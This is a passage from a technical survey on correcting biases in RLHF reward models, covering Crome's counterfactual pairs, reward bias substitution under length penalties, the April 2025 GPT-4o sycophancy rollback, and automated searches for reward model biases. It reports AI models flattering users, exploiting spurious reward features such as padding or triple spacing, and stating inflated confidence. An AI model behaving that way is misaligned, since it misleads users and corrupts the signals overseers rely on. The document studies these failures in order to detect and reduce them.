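Srivastava and colleagues reverse the usual procedure. Their method, Crome, names the attributes that make an answer good and leaves the spurious ones unnamed. It adds pairs that differ in a quality attribute, so that the reward model has better things to learn from than length or style. Starting from an ordinary preference pair, the steps are:

1. Ask a language model, here Gemini 2.0 Flash, for five attributes that matter for the question, and for the elements of an answer that raise or lower each one.
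2. Have it make the chosen answer worse on one attribute at a time. Label the original as better than each degraded version.
3. Have it make the rejected answer better on one attribute at a time. Label each improved version as better than the original.
4. Check each rewrite with another prompt, which asks whether the intended attribute changed clearly and everything else stayed the same.
5. Take pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, attach them to an unrelated question, and label them as ties.
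6. Keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model misses the label by at least 0.2, as in RRM.

The loss for a tie is the average of the Bradley-Terry losses for the two possible labels. It is lowest, at 0.69, when both answers score the same, and rises to 1.13 when their scores differ by 2. (The printed formula has an extra minus sign, which would push tied answers apart.)

The ties are included because improving a quality attribute can also change a spurious one. Making an answer more complete usually makes it longer, so the pairs from step 3 can also teach the model that longer is better. Under an unrelated question, the extra content is worthless but the extra length remains, so the tie teaches the model not to reward that length. This method has the same limitation as RRM. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only when the content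 is relevant, but the answers a policy is likely to write are relevant, so the model would still favour bullet points in them.

They also prove that training on pairs that differ in a single attribute can recover the true reward, with an error that grows only slowly as the number of spurious attributes increases. The proof assumes that changing a quality attribute leaves every spurious attribute unchanged, which excludes cases where making a response more complete also makes it longer.

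### Crome's gains and ablations

The researchers trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs, which the method expanded to about 3.5 times its size. They compared Crome with RRM and an ordinary reward model on RewardBench. "Pairwise" models read both responses together, and "scoring" models give each response its own score:

| Language model and type | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
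|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, pairwise | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, scoring | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pairwise | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, scoring | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, pairwise | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, scoring | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Crome's gains over RRM were largest in safety, at 6 to 12 points, and reasoning, at 1 to 10 points. On Chat Hard, Crome did better than RRM in three cases and worse in three. So the method seems mainly to improve how the reward model judges content, and its advantage is least clear on Chat Hard, where length bias lowers accuracy the most.

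The strongest evidence that changing the training pairs also reduces reliance on surface features comes from reWordBench, which alters the wording or layout of RewardBench's texts while mostly preserving their meaning. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt reWordBench from its description because its developers hadn't released it. On this rebuilt version, using Gemma 2 9B with pairwise comparison, the ordinary model was 60.0% accurate, RRM 64.7% and Crome 72.7%. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the three were within about a point of each other, with Crome slightly behind. None of these tests directly measures how much padding or flattery changes a score.

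In best-of-32 selection, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice on 45% of prompts and RRM's on 22%. On harmful prompts, the share of selected answers that complied rose with the number of candidates, N, under every reward model. Between N = 2 and N = 32, it rose less with Crome (from 32.2% to 39.4%) than with the ordinary model (from 32.8% to 42.1%). The researchers didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning.

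Their ablations compared several sources of ties:

- **Unrelated questions**, the standard version described above.
- **Paraphrases**, where a language model rewords an answer and the label says the two are equally good.
- **Aligned answers**, where a language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen one in content while keeping its own style.

Every version with ties did better than one without them. Ties built from unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench, and ties built from aligned answers gave the best result on reWordBench. Ties may matter more in Crome than in RRM because Crome's other pairs link quality to length, while RRM's new pairs already balance length across the two sides.

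### When a rewrite changes more than one attribute

All of these methods except balancing add labels that no person gave, and Crome and the length study also add text that no person wrote. A reward model trained on that text learns from the unwanted changes that double rewriting was designed to cancel.

In Crome's own example, two edits that were each meant to change one attribute changed at least two. The user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming, and the five quality attributes are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. To make the chosen answer less clear, Gemini deleted the explanation of how greenhouse gases warm the planet, which also made the answer less complete and shorter. To make it less concise, Gemini added filler and an account of sunlight and forests that contradicts the sentence before it. Both edited answers passed the automatic check.

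The check rejected one rewrite, which was meant to make the other answer more concise. The list of elements used for that rewrite included omitting essential details as a way to raise conciseness, so a version that had lost useful content could have entered the data as the better answer.

In the length study, the researchers trained a classifier to check whether each rewrite had preserved the content, and used it to filter the data. It removed about 1,000 of the 474,000 rewrites meant to keep the content and 5,000 of the 471,000 meant to change it. Either GPT-4o-mini follows these instructions almost perfectly or the filter is too lenient, and a few hundred human judgements would show which.

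### When a tie label is false

Labeling two irrelevant answers as a tie assumes that only relevance makes one answer better than another. *RRM* points out that this is wrong when one irrelevant answer is safe and the other contains dangerous instructions. The rule that relevant answers win can similarly label a harmful answer as better than a harmless one that is off topic. *RRM* proposes removing such pairs with a safety model, or having an AI model check the labels against written rules, but leaves both to future work.

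Filtering by disagreement can make false ties more common. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ties are false, and the first reward model correctly gives the two responses in each of those 50 pairs clearly different scores. The filter keeps all 50 because the scores contradict the labels. If it also keeps 30% of the 950 true ties, the share of false ties rises from 5% to 15%. Developers who use this filter should therefore check the labels after filtering as well as before.

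Ties made by rewriting can also fail because a paraphrase can lose a qualification or a fact. Srivastava and colleagues report that their aligned answers match the chosen answer's content only approximately. They prefer to attach existing answers to an unrelated question, partly because this avoids both problems.

### When the rewriting model leaves its own mark

A language model's recognisable style can become a new spurious attribute. In the length study, A is always preferred to A″, and GPT-4o-mini wrote every A″. These pairs make up just over half of the training data, and the reward model can rank them correctly by learning to penalise GPT-4o-mini's style, without comparing the content. The repair in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* carries the same risk because there, too, the language model edits only the rejected response.

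Crome reduces this risk by design. Gemini's text is labeled worse when it degrades a chosen answer and better when it improves a rejected one, so before filtering, Gemini's text is on each side equally often. Srivastava and colleagues describe a further safeguard, in which the language model restores a degraded answer to its original quality and the restored version is labeled as tied with the original. The two should differ mainly in the traces of rewriting. A simpler check for any of these methods is to count how often the rewriter's text is labeled better in the final data.

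The researchers also replaced Gemini with Gemma 3 27B, a weaker open model. Crome still beat RRM, but its lead shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method doesn't simply pass on the language model's knowledge. The drop suggests that the quality of the rewrites still matters a lot.

Crome relies on a language model both to list the attributes of a good answer and to write the answers. Since language-model judges tend to overrate flattery, the model could list a warm, validating tone as one of those attributes. Crome would then produce pairs in which the more flattering answer is labeled as preferred. The check in step 4 would pass these pairs because it tests only whether the listed attribute changed, so the developer has to read the lists to catch the problem.

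## Testing the corrected reward by optimising against it

The usual test of a correction is to measure the correlation between the corrected scores and the attribute on audit data. A correlation near zero is weak evidence that the correction worked. As earlier sections showed, the fitting procedure can produce this result automatically, and a correlation pooled across prompts can hide a dependence on the attribute among answers to the same prompt. A policy trained on the corrected reward will also write answers unlike those in the audit data, and the correlation may not stay near zero for them.

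In a May 2026 preprint, since revised, Lamparth and colleagues describe how a correction can make answers shorter while optimisation shifts to another spurious attribute. They call this reward bias substitution. To find out whether it has happened, a developer has to optimise against the corrected reward and look at the resulting answers.

### How removing one term shifts another attribute

Suppose a starting policy's answers vary in length and in how confident they sound. Each attribute has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.5 because longer answers contain more hedging. The reward model favours both:

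r = 0.8 × length + 0.4 × confidence

If the attributes follow a joint normal distribution and the reward is linear, KL-penalised training has a simple exact solution. The average of each attribute shifts by its covariance with the reward, divided by the KL weight β. With β at 1, the shifts are

length: 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.6

confidence: 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1 = 0

The answers get longer but no more confident. The reward model gives higher scores to confident answers, but it also gives higher scores to longer ones, which hedge more, so the two effects cancel.

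If the developer removes the length term, the reward is 0.4 × confidence, and the shifts become

length: 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2

confidence: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

Confidence now rises, although its coefficient was 0.4 all along. The reward for length had been holding it down.

In practice a developer doesn't know the coefficient of 0.8. Regressing the reward on length alone gives a slope of 0.6, and subtracting that leaves 0.2 × length + 0.4 × confidence. The table compares the three rewards:

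| Reward | Correlation with length in the starting policy's answers | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.87 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Length term removed | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Regression on length subtracted | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The last row passes the usual audit perfectly, and the policy's answers stay the same length, as intended. An evaluator would notice the side effect only by also measuring confidence.

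The correction can raise or lower average quality, depending on how quality correlates with length. Suppose the reward also includes quality with a coefficient of 1, and quality is correlated with length but not with confidence. Removing the length term then changes average quality by −0.8 times the correlation between quality and length. Quality falls by 0.24 if that correlation is 0.3 and rises by 0.24 if it is −0.3.

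Real attributes can be linked in similar ways. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that an AI judge classed as endorsing the poster were 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore make agreement with the user more common. But the link is uncertain, because it disappeared when the researchers measured sycophancy using the models' separate one-word verdicts.

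### Classifying the outcome

To classify a correction, Lamparth and colleagues train two policies from the same starting model, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They then compare the policies' average true quality and their average for each spurious attribute the correction does not target.

| Change in quality | Other spurious attributes stay the same | Another spurious attribute shifts |
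|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with substitution |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

With real data no average stays exactly the same, so the researchers suggest treating a change as zero if it is within the margin of error. Success with substitution is easy to mistake for plain success, because the answers improve and most evaluations check only for that.

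The definitions leave out the targeted attribute, so a developer has to check separately that it fell. They also count a shift in either direction, so a length correction that reduced flattery would count as substitution. A developer should therefore report the direction of each shift as well as its size.

The outcome can also depend on the audit data used to estimate the correction. A length correction fitted to human labels and one fitted to AI labels may subtract different amounts, and one may succeed where the other fails.

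### What audit data can and can't establish

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from audit data alone can reliably tell these outcomes apart. For any KL weight, they construct four starting policies that share the same reward model, correction, audit data and definition of true quality. Everything an audit can measure is therefore identical in the four cases, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response, yet the correction has a different outcome in each.

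Here is a version with numbers. The reward is length + confidence + quality, the correction removes length, and β is 1. The three attributes are uncorrelated in the audit data, but not always in the starting policy's answers:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
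| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with substitution |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(In the published proof, the correlation in the two middle rows is +0.5, so confidence falls there. The proof works with either sign, but the negative one is closer to what most people would call substitution.)

The normal distributions and linear rewards make the example easy to calculate and don't weaken the result, because one counterexample refutes a general claim. But the theorem doesn't show how often audits mislead in practice. It also depends on the audit data differing from the starting policy's answers. If a developer audits a sample of those answers and knows β, they can estimate both optimised policies without training either, by weighting each answer by e^(r/β), first with the original reward and then with the corrected one. This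 works poorly when the optimised policy often produces answers that the starting policy rarely produces, because the sample will contain few of them.

A reward model's audit score partly predicts the quality of a policy optimised against it. Wen and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and then optimised policies against them. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 with best-of-N and 0.61 with PPO. Accuracy is therefore useful for choosing between reward models when it differs widely, but models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

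A second theorem states what would be enough. If the developer can also examine the answers of both optimised policies, knows their true quality, and has a list that separates the spurious attributes from the relevant ones, they can always identify the outcome. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by exactly these changes. It assumes that:

- rewards and attributes are bounded on the starting policy's answers
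- no attribute on the list duplicates another
- each attribute can vary while the others stay fixed
- both policies are exact solutions of the KL-penalised problem.

A version for DPO drops the last assumption and simply compares the policies before and after the correction.

The test's harder requirements are a measure of true quality and a list of the spurious attributes. Developers have to use a stand-in for true quality, such as factual accuracy. If optimisation starts to exploit a spurious attribute that isn't on the list, the test will miss it.

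### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in an actual training run. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, on prompts from UltraFeedback with Skywork Llama 8B as the reward model. The algorithm was GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt, here four, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was

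corrected reward = reward − λ × tokens / 100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four policies with different random seeds at each setting, for 600 steps each.

They then asked each policy 1,000 TriviaQA questions and had it state the probability that its answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answers were correct. To measure sycophancy, the researchers challenged the policy's answers to other questions and counted how often it abandoned a correct one. The table gives means with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

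| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy, % | 60 | 61 (59–62) | 61 (59–63) | 62 (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy, % | 56 | 56 (53–58) | 52 (47–57) | 41 (29–52) |
| Average stated confidence, % | 81 | 80 (78–82) | 82 (80–83) | 84 (82–85) |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
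| Correct answers abandoned, % | 65 | 58 (52–64) | 65 (59–70) | 60 (54–66) |

With λ at 8, the policies wrote shorter answers, as intended, but got far fewer TriviaQA questions right and stated slightly higher confidence in their answers. The AUC, which measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, also fell. Adding a few points to every stated probability wouldn't change the AUC, so the policies did more than inflate their confidence.

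Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. The policies trained without a penalty stayed close to the starting model on accuracy and confidence, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

The researchers class this as harmful substitution, treating TriviaQA accuracy as true quality and stated confidence as the other spurious attribute. The evidence is stronger for a loss of accuracy than for substitution. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with λ at 8. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 points of that 19-point increase, and higher confidence for only 4. Sounding more confident can't by itself make an answer wrong, so the penalty must have lowered accuracy in some other way.

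The proposed mechanism is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and the reward model already prefers confident answers. This is plausible because Fein and colleagues found that the same reward model penalises hedging. But the researchers didn't test whether the reward for confidence drove the change. They suggest testing this by regressing the reward on stated confidence among answers to the same prompt, with length held fixed. They also didn't count refusals, which could lower TriviaQA accuracy, though they argue that refusals are an unlikely explanation.

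### How much weight the experiment can bear

The experiment used one starting model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Even for this setup, the size of the effect is very uncertain, because the accuracy interval at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

A more serious objection is that the researchers chose the penalty's strength, λ, by hand, without estimating how much the reward model overvalued length. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little length bias to remove. With λ at 8, answers ended up 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's, which suggests that the penalty rewarded the policy for being brief.

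The setting closest to a correction is λ = 4, where the average length was 188 tokens, compared with 192 for the starting model. Accuracy and confidence both moved in the harmful direction there, but the intervals overlap those for λ = 0. The researchers attribute the unclear result to having only four seeds. That may be right, but the clear evidence of harm comes from a penalty that overshot. The result is still relevant because many developers also choose a fixed penalty by hand.

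A useful further experiment would estimate the reward model's reliance on length from counterfactual pairs and subtract only that. Another would compare policies that have moved equally far from the starting model, since using the same β and number of steps doesn't guarantee this.

Miao and colleagues (2025), whom Lamparth and colleagues cite, provide some supporting evidence. They trained three other language models using PPO with a fixed length penalty, and the win rate still fell late in training. The remaining fault was excessive refusal, which they showed with examples but didn't measure against an unpenalised policy, so we can't tell whether the penalty increased refusals or just failed to prevent them.

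An older precedent comes from image classification. In *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that reducing a classifier's use of one shortcut can increase its use of another. For example, if training photos of cows usually show grass and carry a certain photographer's watermark, a classifier that can no longer use the grass may rely more on the watermark. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) connects this to the fact that real data contain several shortcuts, while any set of corrective edits addresses only some of them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, similarly criticises standard tests for confirming that a model avoids the known shortcuts without checking whether it now uses meaningful features.

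The parallel is closest for methods that retrain the reward model, such as separate heads or new training pairs, because retraining, unlike subtracting a length term, can change how much the model relies on other attributes. In the linear example, subtracting the length term left the reward for confidence the same and changed only the policy's response to it.

### Re-testing calibration and probes

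Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections, Huang and colleagues' local regression and Fein and colleagues' linear probe, by using the corrected rewards to select the best of 64 answers. The section on probes gave the averages over five reward models. The individual results on AlpacaEval prompts show more clearly what went wrong. Win rates are length-controlled and compare each correction's selections with those of the uncorrected reward model:

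| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation: original | With regression | With probe | Win rate, regression | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

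The regression made all three Skywork models prefer shorter answers to the same prompt, although they had previously preferred longer ones. It strengthened the AllenAI model's existing preference for short answers.

On grade-school maths problems the regression had the opposite effect. All five reward models ended up favouring longer answers to the same problem, and for four of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. The AllenAI model's correlation rose from 0.030 to 0.146, and the accuracy of its selected answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Accuracy for the other models changed by at most 0.6 points. A likely explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is that harder problems have longer solutions and lower rewards. A regression across all problems would then estimate that reward falls with length, and the correction would add reward to longer answers.

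These failures look more like the mixing-up of prompts described earlier than bias substitution, so the fix suggested there might also work here. The probe may have avoided the problem because its direction came from long and short answers to the same prompt.

The re-test also has limits. The researchers used the regression at its default strength instead of tuning it for each reward model, though Huang and colleagues' own code does the same. The regression's win rates are all within 2 points of 50%, so the harm on AlpacaEval is small. All the candidate answers came from a language model with only 1 billion parameters. The researchers didn't measure confidence, sycophancy or any other attribute of the selected answers, so they can't say whether the falls in win rate reflect overcorrection or substitution.

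### What published evaluations report

Lamparth and colleagues then checked 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning for the evidence that their second theorem requires.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality of the optimised policy rose, but other spurious attributes were not fully tracked | 12 |
| No measurement of how the correction changed the optimised policy's quality | 13 |

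None of the 30 works gave enough evidence to establish plain success, and none measured confidence in the optimised policy's answers. A method in the second row may still have worked perfectly, but its evaluation can't rule out substitution. The outcome is undetermined for the 13 works in the last row.

The first row also needs careful reading, because one bad setting is enough to place a work there. It contains Singhal and colleagues' balanced data, Park and colleagues' length-penalised DPO, and work by Bu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Fein and colleagues. For Huang and colleagues and Fein and colleagues, the evidence of failure comes from the re-test above, in which the probe still improved selection for four of the five reward models.

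The standard is demanding, but parts of it are easy to meet. *BiasReducer*'s policy test, described earlier, recorded both wordiness and sycophancy in the trained policies' answers. Extending such a test to confidence would only require asking the judge another question.

### A checklist for judging a claimed correction

Lamparth and colleagues turn their results into recommendations for developers. Combined with the problems found in earlier sections, they give the following checks:

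1. **Optimise against both rewards.** Start from the same policy and use best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one. Compare the answers. Accuracy on a fixed benchmark can't replace this step.
2. **Measure quality independently of the reward.** Use questions with known answers where possible. An AI judge that works from the same criteria as the reward model will tend to repeat its mistakes, and a length-controlled win rate may share the correction's assumptions about length. Include open-ended questions, since multiple-choice accuracy missed the damage in the GRPO run.
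3. **Track attributes that the correction didn't target.** For a length correction, measure at least confidence and sycophancy in the optimised answers, and preferably hedging and formatting. Publish the list, and claim only that no substitution occurred among the attributes on it. Automated searches for biases, which the next section covers, can suggest further entries.
4. **Report within-prompt correlations.** A pooled correlation can fall to zero while the dependence that optimisation exploits gets stronger.
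5. **Compare the spread of rewards before and after.** Rescale the corrected reward, as earlier sections recommended, whether the spread has shrunk or grown. It can grow when the removed term had been offsetting others.
6. **Try partial corrections.** If quality falls, subtract a quarter, a half and three quarters of the estimated effect. If one of these beats the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the attribute probably carries useful information that the correction can't separate from the bias.
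7. **Change the starting policy and the audit data.** Repeat the test with a policy from a different model family, and re-estimate the correction on data from different raters, for example human instead of AI labels. A result that holds for only one combination may not hold for the next policy trained on the reward.
8. **Repeat the training runs and report the uncertainty.** Use several random seeds, and decide in advance how large a shift would count as substitution. With ten attributes, each tested at the 5% level, there can be up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent, so a small shift in a single attribute needs a second run to confirm it.

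## Biases that nobody named in advance

Almost every correction so far requires the developer to already suspect an attribute. A regression needs the attribute's value for each response, a probe needs responses with and without it, a separate head needs something to predict, and counterfactual pairs need an instruction for the rewriting model. RRM and Crome are partial exceptions. RRM weakens unnamed attributes that don't depend on the prompt, and Crome names what makes an answer good instead of naming the spurious attributes. With the other methods, any bias missing from the developer's list stays in the reward.

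### Why preference data can't separate quality from bias

It would be convenient if training could sort out quality and bias by itself. The Bradley-Terry loss can't do this, because it depends only on the total score. Suppose raters' choices reflect quality plus small bonuses for length and flattery:

| Answer | Quality | Length bonus | Flattery bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and plain | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
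| Weaker but flattering | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

A developer who measures length can train a separate head to capture the length bonus. The other head still ranks the flattering answer first, scoring it 1.3 against 1.0. The developer may call this the quality head, but it has learned everything the length head didn't. *ODIN* acknowledges that all but one of the heads need supervision. The remaining head absorbs every bias that nobody measured.

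Searching the text for independent factors doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose quality q and flattery f are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mixtures (q + f)/√2 and (q − f)/√2 are then also independent, with the same distribution, so a network that searches for independent factors can't distinguish q and f from the mixtures. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that hidden variables like these generally can't be identified without further assumptions. Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result in 2019 for neural networks trained to separate factors without labels.

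The developer has to bring in information from outside the preference data, such as a measurement, a second judge or an assumption about the raters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

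OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a model update before launching it. Standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and none of its deployment evaluations tracked it. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well.

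OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company said that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It doesn't claim that the ratings alone were responsible.

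OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and the company's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. Sycophancy was missing only from the list of things to test before launch, and adding a known bias to that list is much easier than finding one nobody has thought of. The case also shows how a test can share a bias with the training signal. OpenAI's user tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the update had just added those ratings to the reward. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on that measure.

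OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy to its deployment evaluations and committing to block launches over qualitative concerns, even when the metrics look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to expand its evaluations to identify problems beyond sycophancy. To do that, developers need a way to find attributes they haven't thought to test.

### Searching for what a reward model likes and a judge doesn't

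Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use language models to propose and test such attributes. They count an attribute as a bias if adding it to answers raises the average reward, while a separate AI judge prefers the edited answer less than half of the time. Their search works as follows:

1. Choose a topic, such as requests for the assistant's opinion of politicians. Have a language model write prompts on it, collect answers from six open models, and score them with the reward model.
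2. Show a language model several answers to one prompt and ask which features are more common in the low-scoring ones. The scores are upside down, so these are really the answers with high rewards. The reversal encourages the model to describe their features as faults.
3. Have a language model add each proposed feature to existing answers with as few other changes as possible. Measure the change in reward, and have Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the original against the edited version.
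4. Keep the features that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge. Ask a language model for variations of them, then test again.

The researchers applied this to Skywork Llama 8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. After the search, they tested the surviving features on new prompts with three rewriting models, removed duplicates, and kept only the features they considered undesirable. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 had statistically significant effects on both the reward model and the judge.

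The strangest candidate was putting three spaces between words. The search reached it in four stages:

| Feature | Change in reward | Judge's preference for the edited answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The sequence began with a single answer that contained a typo. The reward model penalised typos and repeated words, but two rounds of variations led to triple spacing, which it rewarded. Few developers would have included triple spacing in a list of likely biases.

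Another candidate from the search matters more in practice. On questions about invented events, the reward model appeared to favour short, unsourced quotations from a named official. The researchers suspected that this was one instance of a broader bias, which they described as a preference for specific but false detail about the event. Adding such detail raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the edited answer only 16% of the time.

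The measurements have the weakness described in the section on measuring attributes. To save money, the researchers mostly compared each edited answer with the original instead of rewriting it twice. Many of the originals came from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, so a rewriting model could easily fix a mistake while adding the feature. Using three rewriting models doesn't prevent this if all three make similar fixes. Repeating the final test with double rewriting would show how many of the 10 results still hold.

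The researchers also tested whether their method could detect a planted bias. They changed a reward model's scores to favour section headers, lists or openings such as "Sure". The first round of proposals often included the right feature, even when random noise made the bias hard to see in the scores. The success rate was highest when only some of the sampled answers had the feature. These rates are rough because each setting had only ten trials, and all three planted features are familiar ones that a language model might propose anyway.

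### Explanations that have to work in both directions

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy run a new search for each topic. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to explain a reward model's choices in a single step. The language model reads two answers to a prompt and describes features of the higher-scoring one that may have raised its reward.

He et al. first train the explainer on explanations written by GPT-4o. The explainer then proposes several features for each pair of answers, and a language model tests each feature with two edits. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its reward. He et al. then use DPO to train the explainer to prefer explanations that pass both tests over those that don't.

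Testing both directions gives some protection against careless rewriting. If the rewriting model tends to improve every text it edits, the first test becomes easier to pass but the second becomes harder, so a feature that has no effect on the reward is unlikely to pass both just because of these improvements.

Training improved the explanations, but only 38–48% of them passed both tests afterward, depending on the reward model and the explainer. GPT-4o's own explanations passed 35–38% of the time, and those from an older method, which picks from a fixed list of attributes, passed 19–23% of the time. If each edit moved the reward up or down at random, 25% would pass.

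To look for biases, He and colleagues generated explanations for 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. After filtering and grouping them, they arrived at six candidates:

- padding an answer with words that add little
- using polished or technical language to seem expert
- restating the user's own context
- adding related uses or topics that the user didn't ask about
- using more assertive wording
- adding precise ranges of uncertainty to seem credible.

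This list partly depends on earlier work. He and colleagues added examples from Bharadwaj and colleagues' study to the explainer's training data to cover more kinds of reward hacking. Padding and expert-sounding language closely resemble two attributes in that study, length and jargon. Rediscovering known biases is a useful check, but it provides little evidence about unknown ones.

He and colleagues then tried to remove the biases with the same repair as Bharadwaj and colleagues, adding each one to rejected answers only. They also fine-tuned each reward model on the same amount of ordinary preference data, a control that many of the earlier studies lack. The table gives accuracy in %:

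| Reward model | RewardHackBench: original | Ordinary data | Targeted pairs | JudgeBiasBench: original | Ordinary data | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

Ordinary data alone produced at least 60% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs accounted for most of the gain for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B. The Skywork model barely changed on either test. General accuracy on a third benchmark, JudgeBench, stayed within about 1.7 points of the original for all three models. He and colleagues didn't optimise a policy against the corrected rewards, so side effects of the kind described in the previous section remain untested.

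### Patterns that a program can check

A description such as "polished language" leaves room for disagreement about which answers have it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) avoids this by having a language model write each proposed pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The model sees training examples without their labels, so it can't describe what distinguishes one label from another.

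The method then runs the code on the whole dataset and tests whether each pattern predicts a label. It runs these tests on one part of the data, corrects for the number of tests, and keeps only the associations that reappear in the other part. Because a strong association doesn't show that a trained model uses the pattern, the researchers also have a language model edit the pattern out of some texts while preserving the correct label, then measure how the trained model's predictions change.

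Ravuru and Srivastava applied this mainly to classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns that predicted the labels, one classifier relied on nine and another on six. Neither relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although that pattern multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten. In a check of 100 edited texts, 94 still had the right label.

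They also ran the first two stages on RewardBench 2. Length and formatting predicted the worse answer in the section on staying focused, while headers were informative in the section on factual accuracy. But they didn't test any reward model, so these results describe the benchmark's data and can't show what a reward model relies on.

A developer shouldn't necessarily remove these patterns. An apologetic refusal had an odds ratio of 161, the strongest in the safety section, probably because refusing is the right response to many of those prompts. A correction that removed the reward for refusals could therefore make a model less safe. The researchers make a similar point about film reviews, where words such as "great" predict a positive label because they express the opinion that the label records.

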